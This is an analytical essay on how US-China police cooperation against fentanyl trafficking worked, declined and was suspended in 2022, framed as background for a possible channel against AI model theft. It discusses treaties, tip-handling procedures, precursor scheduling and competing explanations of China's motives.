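# How China Suspended and Resumed Law Enforcement Cooperation with the United States after 2022, and What It Implies for a Channel against AI Model Theft

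## How police cooperation between the United States and China works

Police, prosecutors and regulators in the United States and China cooperate by sending each other tips, evidence and requests. For the past decade, they have worked together mainly on fentanyl, a potent synthetic opioid that doctors use as a painkiller and traffickers sell on the street. Synthetic opioids, chiefly fentanyl, killed about 37,393 people in the United States in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026). Deaths peaked at 77,695 in the twelve months to June 2023. Traffickers now make most of the drug in Mexico, using chemicals mainly from China.

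The Ministry of Public Security (MPS), China's national police ministry, is the main Chinese agency in police cooperation with the United States. It usually works with the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). China suspended this cooperation in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and in November 2023 agreed to resume it. A channel against AI model theft would probably need many of the same offices, so its prospects depend partly on how officials in those offices have handled fentanyl.

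### Four kinds of cooperation

Cooperation covers police tips, formal legal assistance, regulatory action and the return of wanted people. These activities run through different offices, and one can stop while another continues.

The simplest form of cooperation is a tip, in which one police force tells another what it knows and the second decides what to do about it. This doesn't require a treaty, only people who know whom to call. The DEA and the MPS have exchanged drug intelligence since 2002 through a body that Americans call the Bilateral Drug Intelligence Working Group, which has met eleven times. The tenth meeting, in November 2024, was the first since 2018, according to DEA's *Tenth Bilateral Drug Intelligence Working Group in Shanghai, China* (2024). China sent customs officials, prosecutors, central bank staff and officers from provincial police bureaus to the eleventh, in Colorado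 in February 2026, according to DEA's *U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration and the People's Republic of China Hold Bilateral* (2026). The provincial officers matter most in practice because they do the investigating.

The Joint Liaison Group on law enforcement cooperation sits above the intelligence exchange. The two governments made it permanent in 2005, with yearly meetings and a remit ranging from narcotics and fugitives to intellectual property infringement, according to JURIST's *China and US sign law enforcement cooperation agreement* (2005). A Counternarcotics Working Group reported to it, according to the Justice Department (2015). A re-created working group of the same name first met on 30 January 2024. The FBI and the MPS added their own counternarcotics group in January 2026.

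The DEA also keeps agents in China, though fewer than before. It closed its Shanghai and Guangzhou offices in 2024 and kept those in Beijing and Hong Kong. The United States therefore also reduced the channel, in a year when cooperation was supposedly recovering. The agency never publicly explained the closures, but its head reportedly told staff that resources were short, according to the Congressional Research Service.

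Tips give a prosecutor little to put before a jury. Mutual legal assistance lets one government formally ask another for evidence that a court can use. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Mutual Legal Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2000) governs these requests between the United States and China, and covers witness statements, documents, searches and seizures. Requests pass between the US Attorney General and China's Ministry of Justice, a different channel from the Chinese police, who receive tips. Either side may refuse a request if the conduct is not a crime under its own law, or if helping would harm its sovereignty, security or "other essential interests", but it must give its reasons. Either side may end the agreement on six months' notice. Article 21 lets both countries help each other through other arrangements, which covers the informal exchange of tips.

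In practice the formal route has worked badly. Justice Department officials went to China in April and August 2018 to discuss the country's repeated failure to answer requests (Zagaris, 2019). In one investigation, prosecutors had given up on the agreement and subpoenaed three Chinese banks directly. The judge sided with them, and the court's view was that for such records the agreement "is not a real alternative" (quoted in Paul, Weiss, *Court Finds that U.S. Investigative Interests Outweigh Violation of Chinese Law*). That view should be treated with a little caution, because the department was in litigation and needed the court to believe that the formal route was useless. But *The Past, Present, and Future of United States-China Mutual Legal Assistance* (Scolaro, 2019) reaches a similar view from a wider survey, finding that nobody outside the two governments enforces or oversees the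 agreement and that neither government has much incentive to do more under it.

Regulatory action needs no bilateral agreement. Each government decides under its own law which substances to schedule, meaning to place on a legal control list so that making or selling them without permission is an offence. United Nations drug conventions oblige both to control whatever is on the international lists. An American request that China schedule a substance is therefore more diplomacy than police work. Scheduling is also harder to reverse quietly than police cooperation, because a government has to remove a drug from its control list publicly, while a police force can stop answering messages overnight without announcing it. China's 2019 listing of the whole fentanyl family stayed in force through the 2022 suspension.

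Returning people has the weakest legal basis of the four forms of cooperation, because the United States and China have no extradition treaty. Lipkowitz writes that almost all common-law countries decline to sign one with China, and attributes this to the checks their courts and legislatures place on extradition. The United States and China rely instead on deportation and goodwill. In July 2024 China returned an American wanted for alleged child sexual assault. In April 2026 US immigration officers sent back a Chinese drug suspect surnamed Han, and in July the United States handed over a man surnamed Liu, whom China accuses of involvement in kidnapping and killing Chinese citizens in the Philippines. Yang (2026) reports all three cases in *FBI, Chinese police bust synthetic drug traffickers*, for the state newspaper China Daily.

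When China is unwilling to cooperate, American agents wait for a suspect to travel abroad. Two employees of a Chinese chemical company went to Fiji, which expelled them in June 2023, and DEA agents arrested them. A third suspect was still at large when the Justice Department announced the charges. A New York court later sentenced the two employees to 25 and 15 years in prison for importing fentanyl precursors and laundering money (Justice Department, 2025).

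### Precursors, and why the lists lag behind

A fentanyl molecule has a core and some smaller groups of atoms around its edges. Illicit makers buy precursors, chemicals that already contain large pieces of the molecule, and join or alter the pieces in a few reactions. Each precursor is made from precursors of its own, which usually have more ordinary uses.

Drug laws have traditionally listed controlled substances by their exact chemical structure. A chemist who changes one group of atoms at the edge of a molecule therefore creates a substance that is not on the list but may have the same effect on the body. Vanda Felbab-Brown of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, describes this problem in an interview, *The fentanyl pipeline and China's role in the US opioid crisis* (Felbab-Brown and Dews, 2024). The United States pressed China to adopt class scheduling, which controls all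 variants that share the same core structure. China did this for fentanyl in 2019, and Chinese sellers then moved to precursors.

Precursors are harder to control in the same way. The international lists held seven fentanyl precursors in May 2026, while the UN's drug office estimates that laboratories could make thousands of fentanyl-like substances. When a chemical is listed, its seller can switch to a close variant, or to a chemical from one step earlier in the synthesis and leave the extra reaction to the buyer. Many of these chemicals also have large legal markets, so a government cannot ban them outright without hurting its own industry. According to Felbab-Brown, the vast majority of the chemicals used to make illicit fentanyl and methamphetamine are not on any list.

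The sellers are also mostly small. Large Chinese crime syndicates have stayed out of fentanyl precursors, which bring in little money, and left the trade to brokers and family businesses that can quickly change what they sell.

This leads to the main legal dispute between the two governments. American officials point out that sellers send Mexican cartels recipes along with the chemicals, and that prosecutors could charge the sellers with conspiracy or with material support for a criminal group. Chinese officials reply that "we have none of these laws", as Felbab-Brown and Dews report, and that they cannot prosecute people for selling unlisted goods.

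### The path of a tip

A recent case shows most of the path one tip took. American investigators in Texas believed that two Chinese suppliers, Xing and Song, were selling synthetic drugs to a buyer near Dallas, who worked with a partner to soak sheets of paper in the drugs and get them to prison inmates.

The first delay can happen in the United States, because the agency that holds the information decides when to share it. A Chinese official complained to reporters that American agents began investigating a money-changer surnamed Tong in 2019 but told Beijing only in April 2024, according to the South China Morning Post. In the later Texas case, the Americans gave China the two names in early May 2026, the same month a grand jury indicted the buyers.

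The tip then reaches the MPS in Beijing. The ministry's procedural rules, which China's National Immigration Administration publishes in Chinese, cover both formal requests and looser police cooperation, including the exchange of criminal intelligence. Under article 377, the ministry checks a foreign request against Chinese law and any relevant agreement, then passes it to a provincial police department, refers it to another central body, or sends it back. The article sets no deadline for this check, so a request can stall at this stage.

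Provincial police handle the request. If the information is inaccurate or incomplete, under article 378 they ask for more through the province to the ministry, which asks the Americans. The answer comes back through the same channel. The rules don't limit how many times this may happen. The United States has responded to China in a similar way. SHINE's *US confirms talks with China over fugitive corrupt officials* reported that when China handed over a list of more than 150 fugitive officials it wanted back from the United States, the State Department publicly replied that China had agreed to supply more evidence.

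When a request names no deadline, article 379 gives police three months to gather evidence. Officers who miss that deadline must explain why to their superiors in the ministry, but the article requires nothing further of them. The time limit does not seem to apply to a tip that asks for no particular piece of evidence.

Next the police must decide whether anyone has broken Chinese law, and unlisted chemicals can delay a case for years. In 2023 the DEA told the MPS about a chemical trafficking case that led to a father and son in Wuhan surnamed Xia. Xinhua's *Chinese court sentences men in case solved through China-U.S. counternarcotics cooperation* (2026) reported that a court sentenced them on 14 August 2026 to six years and five and a half years. According to a Chinese account that the brokerage Webull carries in machine translation, the tip came in June 2023, and police soon found that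 the Xias were shipping precursors abroad. But the precursors were unregulated, and it took two years to establish that some of the goods contained stimulants on China's control list. The illegal sales continued until July 2024, more than a year after the tip.

The police may have been stalling for those three years, or they may have been willing to act but had no law to use. The date of the tip is also odd, because June 2023 falls inside the suspension. If the date is right, a DEA message reached the MPS and led to an investigation while the two countries officially had no cooperation. However, only Chinese officials, speaking three years later, have vouched for the prompt response.

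Chinese authorities then choose the charge and the penalty. The United States wanted Tong for laundering drug money, but Chinese police detained him for illegal currency exchange, an offence Beijing has its own reasons to pursue. In March 2026 a DEA lead resulted in seven arrests in Wuhan, but the four companies in the case received only administrative penalties, according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026).

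No treaty obliges China to send the suspects it arrests to the United States. Chinese police acted quickly against Xing and Song, arresting them and 19 others in mid-August, about three and a half months after the tip. Both now face charges in Texas that carry ten years to life, but they are being held in China. Chinese police can also act on a tip and pass over the people the Americans most want. AP reported that a 2017 tip led them to a fentanyl ring in the city of Xingtai, and that a court sentenced nine members in 2019, one of them to death with a two-year reprieve. VICE News noted that when officials first announced the raid, they did not mention two alleged kingpins under American indictment.

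The two governments also describe the Texas case differently. DEA's *Chinese Nationals Arrested in China as Homeland Security Task Force Works* (2026) credits the MPS with seizing 475 kilograms of synthetic cannabinoids, which are finished drugs, and closing four manufacturing sites. Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026) mentions only a batch of unlisted precursors, and adds that the names the Americans supplied matched a case Chinese police already had open. If Xinhua is right about what was seized, Chinese police found grounds to arrest 21 people over chemicals that officials had said they could not act on. If the DEA is right, the finished drugs may have supplied the grounds, leaving the old legal gap in place. Neither account gives the Chinese charges or enough detail to judge how much the American tip added to the existing case.

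### Three explanations of why China cooperates

A tip can be delayed at many points, so the willingness of Chinese officials to cooperate matters more than the text of any agreement. People explain this willingness in three ways.

One explanation is that police cooperation follows the general state of relations. China extends it to governments it is courting and withdraws it from governments it has fallen out with. Felbab-Brown reads the 2022 suspension this way, saying China "acted very much according to its standard script". Such cooperation is conditional, meaning it depends on something outside the crime itself. If the explanation is right, China should send tips after summits and stop after quarrels over Taiwan or technology, whatever the United States does or doesn't do about drugs. It should also stop sending them for all crimes at once.

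Another explanation is that China cooperates in exchange for specific American concessions. Felbab-Brown gives evidence for this as well. China expected Washington to cut tariffs after the 2019 scheduling, and became less cooperative when the cut did not come. RANE similarly read the Wuhan arrests of March 2026 as a way to avoid higher tariffs. If this explanation is right, Chinese action should cluster around specific concessions, take forms that are easy to announce and count, and fade if the United States does not make the concessions or loses the ability to make them.

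The remaining explanation is that China cooperates where its own police gain. The Chinese government prides itself on being the world's toughest on drugs, an attitude rooted in the opium trade that foreign powers forced on the country in the nineteenth century. In January 2020, with the tariffs still in place, a Chinese official asked for help in sending MPS officers to the United States for technical training, according to the DEA (2020). Much of the cooperation the two sides now advertise also serves China directly. In May 2026 American and Chinese police joined those of the United Arab Emirates to arrest 276 people in telephone and online fraud centres in Dubai. In February 2025 a DEA lead helped the Chinese coast guard stop a boat carrying nearly five tonnes of methamphetamine in the South China Sea. If self-interest is the motive, such work should continue while the governments quarrel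 over other things, and there should be least cooperation on unlisted precursors, whose victims are mostly American.

These explanations can all be partly true, and Felbab-Brown's account of why China resumed cooperation in 2023 draws on each of them. The first two are hard to tell apart because presidents tend to grant concessions at the same summits that mend relations, so the useful evidence comes from periods when concessions and relations moved separately. One such period began in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Washington had imposed over fentanyl, removing a bargaining chip that neither government had chosen to give up. Another is the end of 2021, when, by Felbab-Brown's account, cooperation was already weakening, more than half a year before Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

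## 2018–2021: the fentanyl ban and the failure of the bargain behind it

Chinese officials were already helping the United States with fentanyl before the two presidents made it part of a trade negotiation. China banned four fentanyl variants in March 2017 and later extended the list to 25 (CNN, 2019). In February 2018 it also put controls on two precursors, NPP and 4-ANPP, which DEA's *China Announces Scheduling Controls On Two Fentanyl Precursor Chemicals* (2018) described as a result of "ongoing collaboration" between the two governments. American officials still wanted China to control all fentanyl variants at once.

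### What the presidents agreed in Buenos Aires

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had dinner in Buenos Aires on 1 December 2018, at the end of a G20 summit. The United States had by then raised tariffs on $250 billion of Chinese goods, according to the Congressional Research Service. After the dinner, the White House announced that Xi had agreed to make fentanyl a controlled substance, "in a wonderful humanitarian gesture". Trump had agreed not to raise the tariff on $200 billion of goods from 10% to 25% on 1 January. The two governments then had 90 days to negotiate over technology transfer, intellectual property, cyber theft and other trade disputes. If they failed to agree, the tariff would go up.

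The only American concession on paper was therefore a delay, which the White House tied to the trade talks and to Chinese purchases of American goods. Nobody publicly said what China would get in return for the fentanyl ban. CNN noted that Chinese officials declined to link the ban to the trade talks, which were still under way, when they announced its details on 1 April 2019.

The evidence for what China expected in return is mainly what its officials said later, mostly in private. Vanda Felbab-Brown's report for Brookings (2022) draws on 94 interviews with officials and experts, nearly all anonymous. A diplomat told Felbab-Brown that Chinese officials claimed to have acted "out of the goodness of their heart" and now believed they had got nothing for it. In later testimony, published by Brookings (2024), Felbab-Brown said China expected lower tariffs from the Trump administration and less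 strategic competition from the Biden administration. The second hope can't have been part of the Buenos Aires bargain, because Joe Biden did not take office until January 2021. Chinese officials seem to have still expected something in return after Trump left office, but changed what they wanted.

The ban took effect on 1 May 2019. The officials Felbab-Brown interviewed considered a class-wide ban a large request, because China had to pass new laws and the United States was the only other major country to control the whole class.

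On the day of the announcement, Liu Yuejin, deputy head of China's National Narcotics Control Commission, complained that American prosecutors had indicted Chinese nationals without first telling their Chinese counterparts. He added that the United States had yet to show that these people had broken Chinese law (McNeil and Kinetz, 2019, *China to regulate all fentanyl drugs as controlled substance*).

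### What the ban changed

By the DEA's count, 97% of the high-purity fentanyl that American officers seized from shipments to the United States in 2016 and 2017 came from China. That figure is not China's share of all the fentanyl Americans used. Parcels from China were small and often more than 90% pure, while Mexican traffickers drove larger loads across the border that were often less than 10% pure. In 2018 American customs officers seized 278 pounds shipped directly from China and 1,500 pounds from Mexico, according to *Illicit Fentanyl from China* (Greenwood and Fashola, 2021), a staff report for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. At those purities, the Chinese parcels would have held roughly 250 pounds of pure fentanyl and the Mexican loads 150 pounds or less.

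Direct shipments then almost stopped. Greenwood and Fashola report seizures of 11.58 pounds (about five kilograms) in the first eight months of 2019. The Congressional Research Service cites another customs series, in which seizures fell from more than 116 kilograms in fiscal year 2017 to less than 200 grams in fiscal year 2019. These figures can't come from the same count, because fiscal year 2019 includes those eight months, but both series fell by more than 90 percent. In 2025 the State Department was still reporting that officers had found "almost no" fentanyl coming directly from China since the ban.

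It is less clear how much of this the ban caused. Felbab-Brown found that direct smuggling fell sharply after Xi's promise, months before the new rule applied. Postal checks were also tightening. The share of Chinese parcels that arrived with advance electronic data, which customs officers use to choose what to open, rose from 32% in October 2017 to 85% in May 2019. Sellers may also have expected a crackdown. Chinese agencies ran an intense campaign in 2019 to tell the industry that the whole class was now under control, and DEA's *Fentanyl Flow to the United States* (2020) lists investigations of known production areas, tighter control of websites and special teams to follow up leads. The DEA considered that Xi had kept his promise.

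The Center for Advanced Defense Studies, a Washington non-profit, found that after May 2019 advertisements for finished fentanyl became much harder to find on the open web, and vendors steered buyers towards precursors that were not controlled. One of these was 4-AP, which a chemist can turn into the controlled precursor 4-ANPP in a single reaction. In March 2021 a senior DEA official described "an unlimited and endless supply of precursor chemicals" going from China to Mexico.

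The ban therefore did what the United States had asked for but left the American drug supply largely intact. Opioids killed 50,963 people in the United States in 2019 and about 69,710 in 2020. The problem had also shifted to unlisted chemicals, which Chinese officials say they have no law to act against. From 2019 on, the United States needed more from China than before the ban, and China had already made its easiest concession.

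### How cooperation shrank

In September 2019, four months after the ban took effect, the office of China's narcotics commission called cooperation with the United States on investigating and prosecuting fentanyl cases "extremely limited", according to Greenwood and Fashola. They also describe the case of Xianbing Gan, a Chinese national whom American agents arrested in November 2018 for laundering cartel money. The DEA informally asked its Chinese counterparts for help several times and got none. China's foreign ministry first said the Americans had never asked, and later said the account holders the DEA was interested in were legitimate businesses. An American court convicted Gan in March 2020.

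Two months later, the Commerce Department made the decision that Chinese officials most often blame. On 22 May 2020, in an announcement unrelated to drugs, it said it would add nine Chinese bodies to its Entity List, the list of foreign organisations to which most American exports need a licence. Eight were companies, and the ninth was the Institute of Forensic Science of the MPS, which the department accused of complicity in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

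The institute, however, includes China's National Narcotics Laboratory. Hua Zhendong, an official there, said that the laboratory monitored illegal production of fentanyl-type drugs and had helped work out the legal definition of the class (Yang, 2023, *US' entity list revisions a step towards bilateral cooperation*, China Daily). DEA delegations had visited it and praised its work. If Hua is right, the United States restricted exports to a laboratory that had worked on a ban the United States had requested. Hua said that the listing created "significant obstacles" to research, but Chinese officials have not said publicly which instruments or supplies the laboratory lost, so outsiders cannot judge the practical damage. The political damage is clearer, as the Congressional Research Service (2023) wrote that China "appeared to back away" from further counternarcotics cooperation after the listing.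 The United States removed the institute from the list in November 2023 as part of the deal to restart cooperation.

A dispute over Hong Kong then disrupted formal legal assistance. After Beijing imposed a national security law on the territory, the United States responded in August 2020 by suspending or ending three agreements with Hong Kong, covering the surrender of fugitives, the transfer of sentenced prisoners and taxes on shipping income (Lee 2020, *US suspends extradition and tax agreements with Hong Kong*). On 20 August, Hong Kong replied by suspending the fugitive agreement and the agreement on mutual legal assistance, which the United States had left in place. It acted on the instruction of the central government in Beijing, according to the Hong Kong government's *Suspension of agreement on surrender of fugitive offenders*.

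The United States was the first to suspend law enforcement cooperation over a political dispute, and China responded by suspending more of it. Informal cooperation in Hong Kong was more likely to survive because the DEA kept its office there. The effect on fentanyl cases is unknown, though the DEA had named Hong Kong as a possible transit point for synthetic opioids from the mainland.

Enforcement inside China also seems to have weakened. Felbab-Brown reports that official messaging about the ban declined after 2020, and that the two countries' working groups came to exchange general information, with little intelligence or prosecution. Greenwood and Fashola report that Chinese regulators often delayed American requests to inspect suspected production sites by several days, long enough for the owners to clean up. The leaders of the Zheng organisation, a family network that prosecutors in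 Ohio had indicted in 2018 for shipping fentanyl and other drugs to 25 countries, were still at large in January 2021.

There is less evidence on China's reporting to the United Nations. Governments can warn each other of suspicious chemical shipments through the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), an independent body that monitors compliance with the UN drug treaties. After the presidents' summit of November 2023, the White House announced that China had "resumed" sharing information on such shipments in real time, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Felbab-Brown's testimony also describes China restarting its reports of drug data to UN agencies. Reporting must therefore have lapsed at some point, but neither account gives a date, and it may have stopped only with the suspension of August 2022. The only early figure is a baseline in the Biden administration's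 drug strategy, which counted six reports in 2020 of precursor trafficking from China or India to North America. Without a figure for 2019, it can't show a decline.

### Had cooperation ended by late 2021?

Felbab-Brown testified that by the end of 2021 China "was no longer interested in meaningfully cooperating" on law enforcement and drugs because it had not received what it expected in return for the ban. This somewhat overstates how far cooperation had fallen.

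American officials still described useful contact well after the Entity List decision. In December 2020 a customs official testified that the agency regularly shared targeting information with the MPS. In May 2021 a Shanghai court sentenced the trafficker Chen Jianping in a case that both countries had investigated, and China invited American officials to attend, according to a Chinese embassy statement in CGTN's *China promotes international cooperation in drug control* (2021). Felbab-Brown's 2022 report says that no other high-profile prosecution seemed to have followed the Hebei case, so it either missed Chen's case or did not count it. Felbab-Brown also warned that China had become a black hole for outsiders trying to observe its police work, so there may have been other prosecutions that foreigners could not see.

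China also let the DEA expand in the country. The agency was still planning its Shanghai office in March 2021 and was operating it by July 2022. China probably would not have admitted more American drug agents if it had abandoned drug cooperation altogether. But it may have given up little by admitting them if its police had stopped telling them much.

A better sign of withdrawal is that China chose not to control certain fentanyl precursors. In July 2021 it controlled synthetic cannabinoids as a class, and that September it added six precursors to its lists. The six did not include 4-AP, which the United States had been asking China to control along with two other fentanyl precursors that had no known legal use. UN member states put all three under international control in March 2022, but by July China had still not reported doing the same. Chinese officials argued that even a chemical with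 no present use should stay off the lists in case researchers found a use for it. That is a possible reason, but a weak one for chemicals that Mexican cartels were already buying.

### Whether the missing reward explains the decline

Independent evidence supports the claim that China pulled back because the United States had not repaid it. In July 2022 the Congressional Research Service reported that Chinese officials were frustrated because their help on drugs had brought no progress in other areas, such as trade. But accounts differ on when cooperation weakened. Felbab-Brown wrote in an essay previewing Brookings' 2022 report, *China and synthetic drugs*, that China had not acted on American indictments or intelligence about traffickers since 2018. The 2024 testimony dates the weakening from 2020. If the earlier date is right, Chinese police had stopped following up American tips before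 the ban took effect, so disappointment over the reward for the ban cannot have been the original cause.

China's own account has the same problem. In its September 2021 statement, the embassy blamed the Entity List for hindering China's fentanyl monitoring and said it had "greatly affected China's goodwill". But cooperation was already "extremely limited" in 2019, before the listing, and the DEA's unanswered requests about Gan almost certainly came before it too. The embassy also insisted that cooperation had remained close and that China had not delayed American requests, which is hard to reconcile with its complaint about lost goodwill. The listing probably made a weak relationship worse, and it gave Chinese officials a specific grievance that Washington could remove.

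The two grievances would call for different remedies. If China stopped helping because it got too little in return, the United States has to keep offering something in return. If it stopped because the United States sanctioned its police laboratory, Washington would mainly need to leave the laboratory alone. In August 2021, a year before the formal suspension, China's foreign ministry gave Reuters the second explanation, saying that the United States "cannot harm China's interests while expecting China to cooperate unconditionally" (Jorgic, 2021).

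Pandemic travel restrictions reportedly kept the Bilateral Drug Intelligence Working Group and the Counter Narcotics Working Group from holding formal meetings, but they don't fully explain the decline in cooperation. The intelligence group had also held no formal meeting in 2019, before the pandemic, and police could still answer messages while borders were closed. The pandemic probably did more harm politically. Officials whom Felbab-Brown interviewed said that exchanges on drugs at international meetings became noticeably worse after the United States began criticising China over the outbreak.

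Australia is a useful comparison because it had no fentanyl bargain with China. The two countries set up a joint drug task force in 2015 that seized large shipments of methamphetamine, and Felbab-Brown considers it the closest police relationship China had with any Western country. Chinese police most wanted Australia to ratify the extradition treaty it had signed in 2006, and they cooperated for years though it never did. Cooperation declined after 2017, when the Australian government began to denounce Chinese interference in its politics and then barred Huawei from its 5G network. By late 2021 a diplomat described the cooperation as "almost totally wiped out".

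The Australian case suggests that China can tolerate not getting a reward it expected while relations are good, and that the state of relations decides whether police cooperation continues. The American record fits this fairly well. The missing reward helps explain why Chinese officials were bitter and perhaps why they held back on 4-AP, but the wider dispute between the two countries better explains why investigations stalled. The ban remained in place, and direct shipments of fentanyl did not recover even after Chinese officials had largely stopped talking about it.

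In July 2022 the Congressional Research Service judged that cooperation "appears to have waned", consistent with the broader decline in US-China relations. The DEA's Shanghai office was open but its Guangzhou office was not, and neither working group was holding formal meetings.

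## August 2022 to November 2023: the suspension and the months without a channel

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan at the start of August 2022, the highest-level American visit to the island in 25 years. China, which claims Taiwan as its territory, responded with its largest ever military exercises there (Martina 2022). On 5 August the Chinese Foreign Ministry added eight diplomatic measures, four of which stopped cooperation between police, prosecutors and immigration officers. Fifteen months passed before the two presidents agreed to restart counternarcotics cooperation.

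### The eight measures

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs cancelled three military exchanges, according to its *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). These were a talk between theatre commanders, who run each side's forces in a region; the Defence Policy Coordination Talks; and the meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, where the two militaries discuss safety at sea. The ministry also suspended cooperation on climate change and in four areas of law enforcement: returning illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime and counternarcotics.

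The Chinese original, printed beside an English translation in the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *ITOW* (2022), uses *quxiao*, "cancel", for the military exchanges and *zanting*, "stop for the time being", for the rest. The verbs mostly fit, because a call or meeting is a single event that can be called off, while police cooperation is continuing work that can be paused. But the ministry also suspended the climate talks, which are meetings too. "Suspend" suggested that China expected to resume the work, but the ministry gave no date or condition. The choice of verb made little difference, because the presidents revived the military exchanges and the drug work at the same summit in November 2023.

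Yang (2022), *Experts: China's countermeasures justified, reasonable*, an article in the state newspaper China Daily, includes an explanation of why China suspended law enforcement cooperation over a dispute about Taiwan. It comes from Huang Jin, deputy head of the China Law Society, an official association of lawyers and legal scholars. Huang said Beijing had concluded that the United States most needed Chinese help with drugs, immigration, transnational crime and judicial work. He argued that Washington had always cooperated only where it wanted to, so suspending cooperation in those areas would work as a sanction and also warn other countries. At the time, the chairman of the British House of Commons' foreign affairs committee was reportedly planning a trip to Taiwan.

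Chen Xiangyang, who directs a Chinese centre for national security studies, told the same newspaper that China would lose little because not much cooperation was left, while the United States would lose more because its drug problem was far worse. But if so little cooperation was left, the United States also had little to lose. The suspension probably worked better as a public rebuke than as a way of withholding police help.

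Huang and Chen were not speaking for the ministry, but their comments fit its list. They also fit the view that Chinese police cooperation follows the general state of relations. If that view is right, we would expect China to stop cooperating on every kind of crime at once, and on paper it did.

### The legal defence

Huang also argued that China was free to suspend these areas because they rested on bilateral memorandums and did not involve international treaties or agreements, or documents that a legislature had to approve.

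This is plausible for most of the police work. Huang did not name the memorandums, but governments often set up working groups and intelligence exchanges through such documents, which either side can usually drop without notice. Even for police work, though, the claim is a little too broad, because the 1988 UN drug convention, which both countries have joined, obliges its members to cooperate against trafficking.

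Huang's defence does not fit legal assistance, which rests on an agreement of 2000 that the UN published in its Treaty Series (United Nations, *No. 50902. United States of America and China*, 2019). Under the text in "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* (2000), a government that receives a request must carry it out promptly and do "everything in its power" to execute it. It must consult the other side before refusing, and it may postpone a request that would interfere with one of its own criminal cases.

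The exception for requests that would harm a country's sovereignty applies only if carrying out the particular request would cause the harm. An American politician's visit to Taipei doesn't make taking a witness statement in a fraud case harmful to China's sovereignty.

No article of the agreement lets either government suspend all of it, and China seems not to have given the six months' notice needed to end it. Notice given on 5 August 2022 would have ended the agreement in February 2023, but in March the U.S. State Department's annual report on drug control abroad, *INCSR 2023 Vol 1* (2023), still described both countries as parties to it.

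Huang may have meant only that no legislature had to approve the agreement, but that is a question of domestic law and doesn't release a government from its promises to another government. China could have made the better argument that its suspension was a countermeasure, which international law sometimes allows a state to take by withholding what it owes to another state that has broken its own obligations. The ministry called its eight measures countermeasures, but it did not identify in its announcement any legal obligation that the United States had broken.

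The legal weakness had no visible consequences. The agreement refers disputes to diplomats, who were already failing to resolve the larger conflict. So a channel backed by a signed agreement stopped on the same day and by the same announcement as channels that may have rested only on memorandums.

### What the two governments said

Rahul Gupta, who ran the White House drug policy office, called the suspension "unacceptable" on 8 August. More than 100,000 Americans had died of overdoses in the past year, and Gupta accused China of withholding help that would bring traffickers to justice. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had discussed fentanyl by phone in July and told their staff to follow up, Martina reported.

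Foreign Ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin replied on 12 August, in remarks published in Xinhua's *China: US to blame for damaging counternarcotics cooperation* (2022). He said the visit had undermined the political foundation of relations and that the American drug crisis had domestic causes. He said China had controlled all fentanyl-type drugs as a class, while the United States had not yet done so permanently. He also complained about the Entity List, sanctions on Chinese companies and large rewards for the arrest of Chinese citizens. China had raised these matters many times without getting a response, he said.

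That last claim is hard to accept as it stands. According to officials who spoke to Semafor, the two sides had met twice to exchange demands. In Washington on 12 November 2021, the Americans asked China to monitor precursor sales and their final buyers more closely, and to use an international coding system that would make shipments easier to trace. In Beijing on 28 March 2022, the Chinese asked the United States to lift the Entity List restrictions on the police forensic institute and its narcotics laboratory, soften its public criticism and permanently ban fentanyl-type drugs as a class. The Americans had therefore heard the complaint about the Entity List but had not acted on it.

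By the autumn Gupta was calling the Taiwan visit a "pretext to step back from the cooperation", as quoted in Lo's *White House confirms China has stopped anti-drug cooperation*. Gupta also said that China had halted "the progress that was being worked on". The two statements are hard to reconcile. If the talks were making progress, China gave up something real over Taiwan, but if the visit was only a pretext, there was little progress to lose. The failed exchange of demands makes the second possibility more likely.

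The drug grievances explain only part of the announcement. On the same day, China also suspended cooperation on the return of immigrants and climate talks, which had nothing to do with the Entity List. The visit best explains when China acted and how widely, while the older grievances help explain why it was willing to include drugs in the suspension.

### What stopped and what continued

By announcing a suspension, China created something it could later agree to lift. It could not easily offer to end a refusal it had never admitted, although an American agent waiting for an answer may see no difference between a formal suspension and a quiet failure to reply.

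Much of the cooperation the United States lacked in late 2022 had stopped before the suspension. For example, the White House said in November 2023 that China's reports to the International Narcotics Control Board had paused for three years, according to the Congressional Research Service. That means the pause began around the end of 2020, so the suspension did not cause it. The pause also casts doubt on Wang's promise that China would, "as always", take part in multilateral drug control.

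Felbab-Brown and Dews date the decline in cooperation to the end of 2021, when Chinese prosecutions stopped and the authorities began restricting what DEA agents could do. In July 2022, before the visit, a White House official told the Senate that the United States was still asking for three things: work on a list of unregulated chemicals to watch more closely, accurate labels on shipments, and checks by sellers on their customers' identities. In September, China's ambassador, Qin Gang, appeared to rule out customer checks, saying they went far beyond UN obligations, according to the Congressional Research Service. The two countries had not been close to agreeing on these checks, so the suspension probably did not change China's answer.

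The suspension stopped the talks. Gupta said that American requests to work together had stalled and that the White House was trying to bring China back to the table. Anne Milgram, then head of the DEA, told lawmakers that Beijing had repeatedly declined requests to stop supplies of precursors, according to the Washington Examiner's *China and Mexico refuse to cooperate with US against fentanyl suppliers*. The pandemic makes the suspension's effect harder to measure. The U.S. State Department wrote that Chinese limits on travel and meetings had "drastically limited" contact in 2022, and mentioned the suspension only after that. In February 2023 Washington itself put off contact over a matter unrelated to drugs, when Secretary of State Antony Blinken called off a trip to Beijing because a Chinese spy balloon was crossing the United States.

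The DEA kept its offices and may have gained one. Its Guangzhou office was not yet open in July 2022, but by December the Congressional Research Service listed it among the offices the DEA maintained, along with Beijing, Shanghai and Hong Kong. If both reports are right, the office opened at about the time China was announcing that drug cooperation had stopped. But open offices didn't necessarily mean much cooperation. According to ABC News' *DEA closing 2 offices in China even as the agency struggles to*, an American official told the Associated Press that China's cooperation was largely in name only, and that agents in the two newer offices had trouble getting visas and worked under numerous restrictions.

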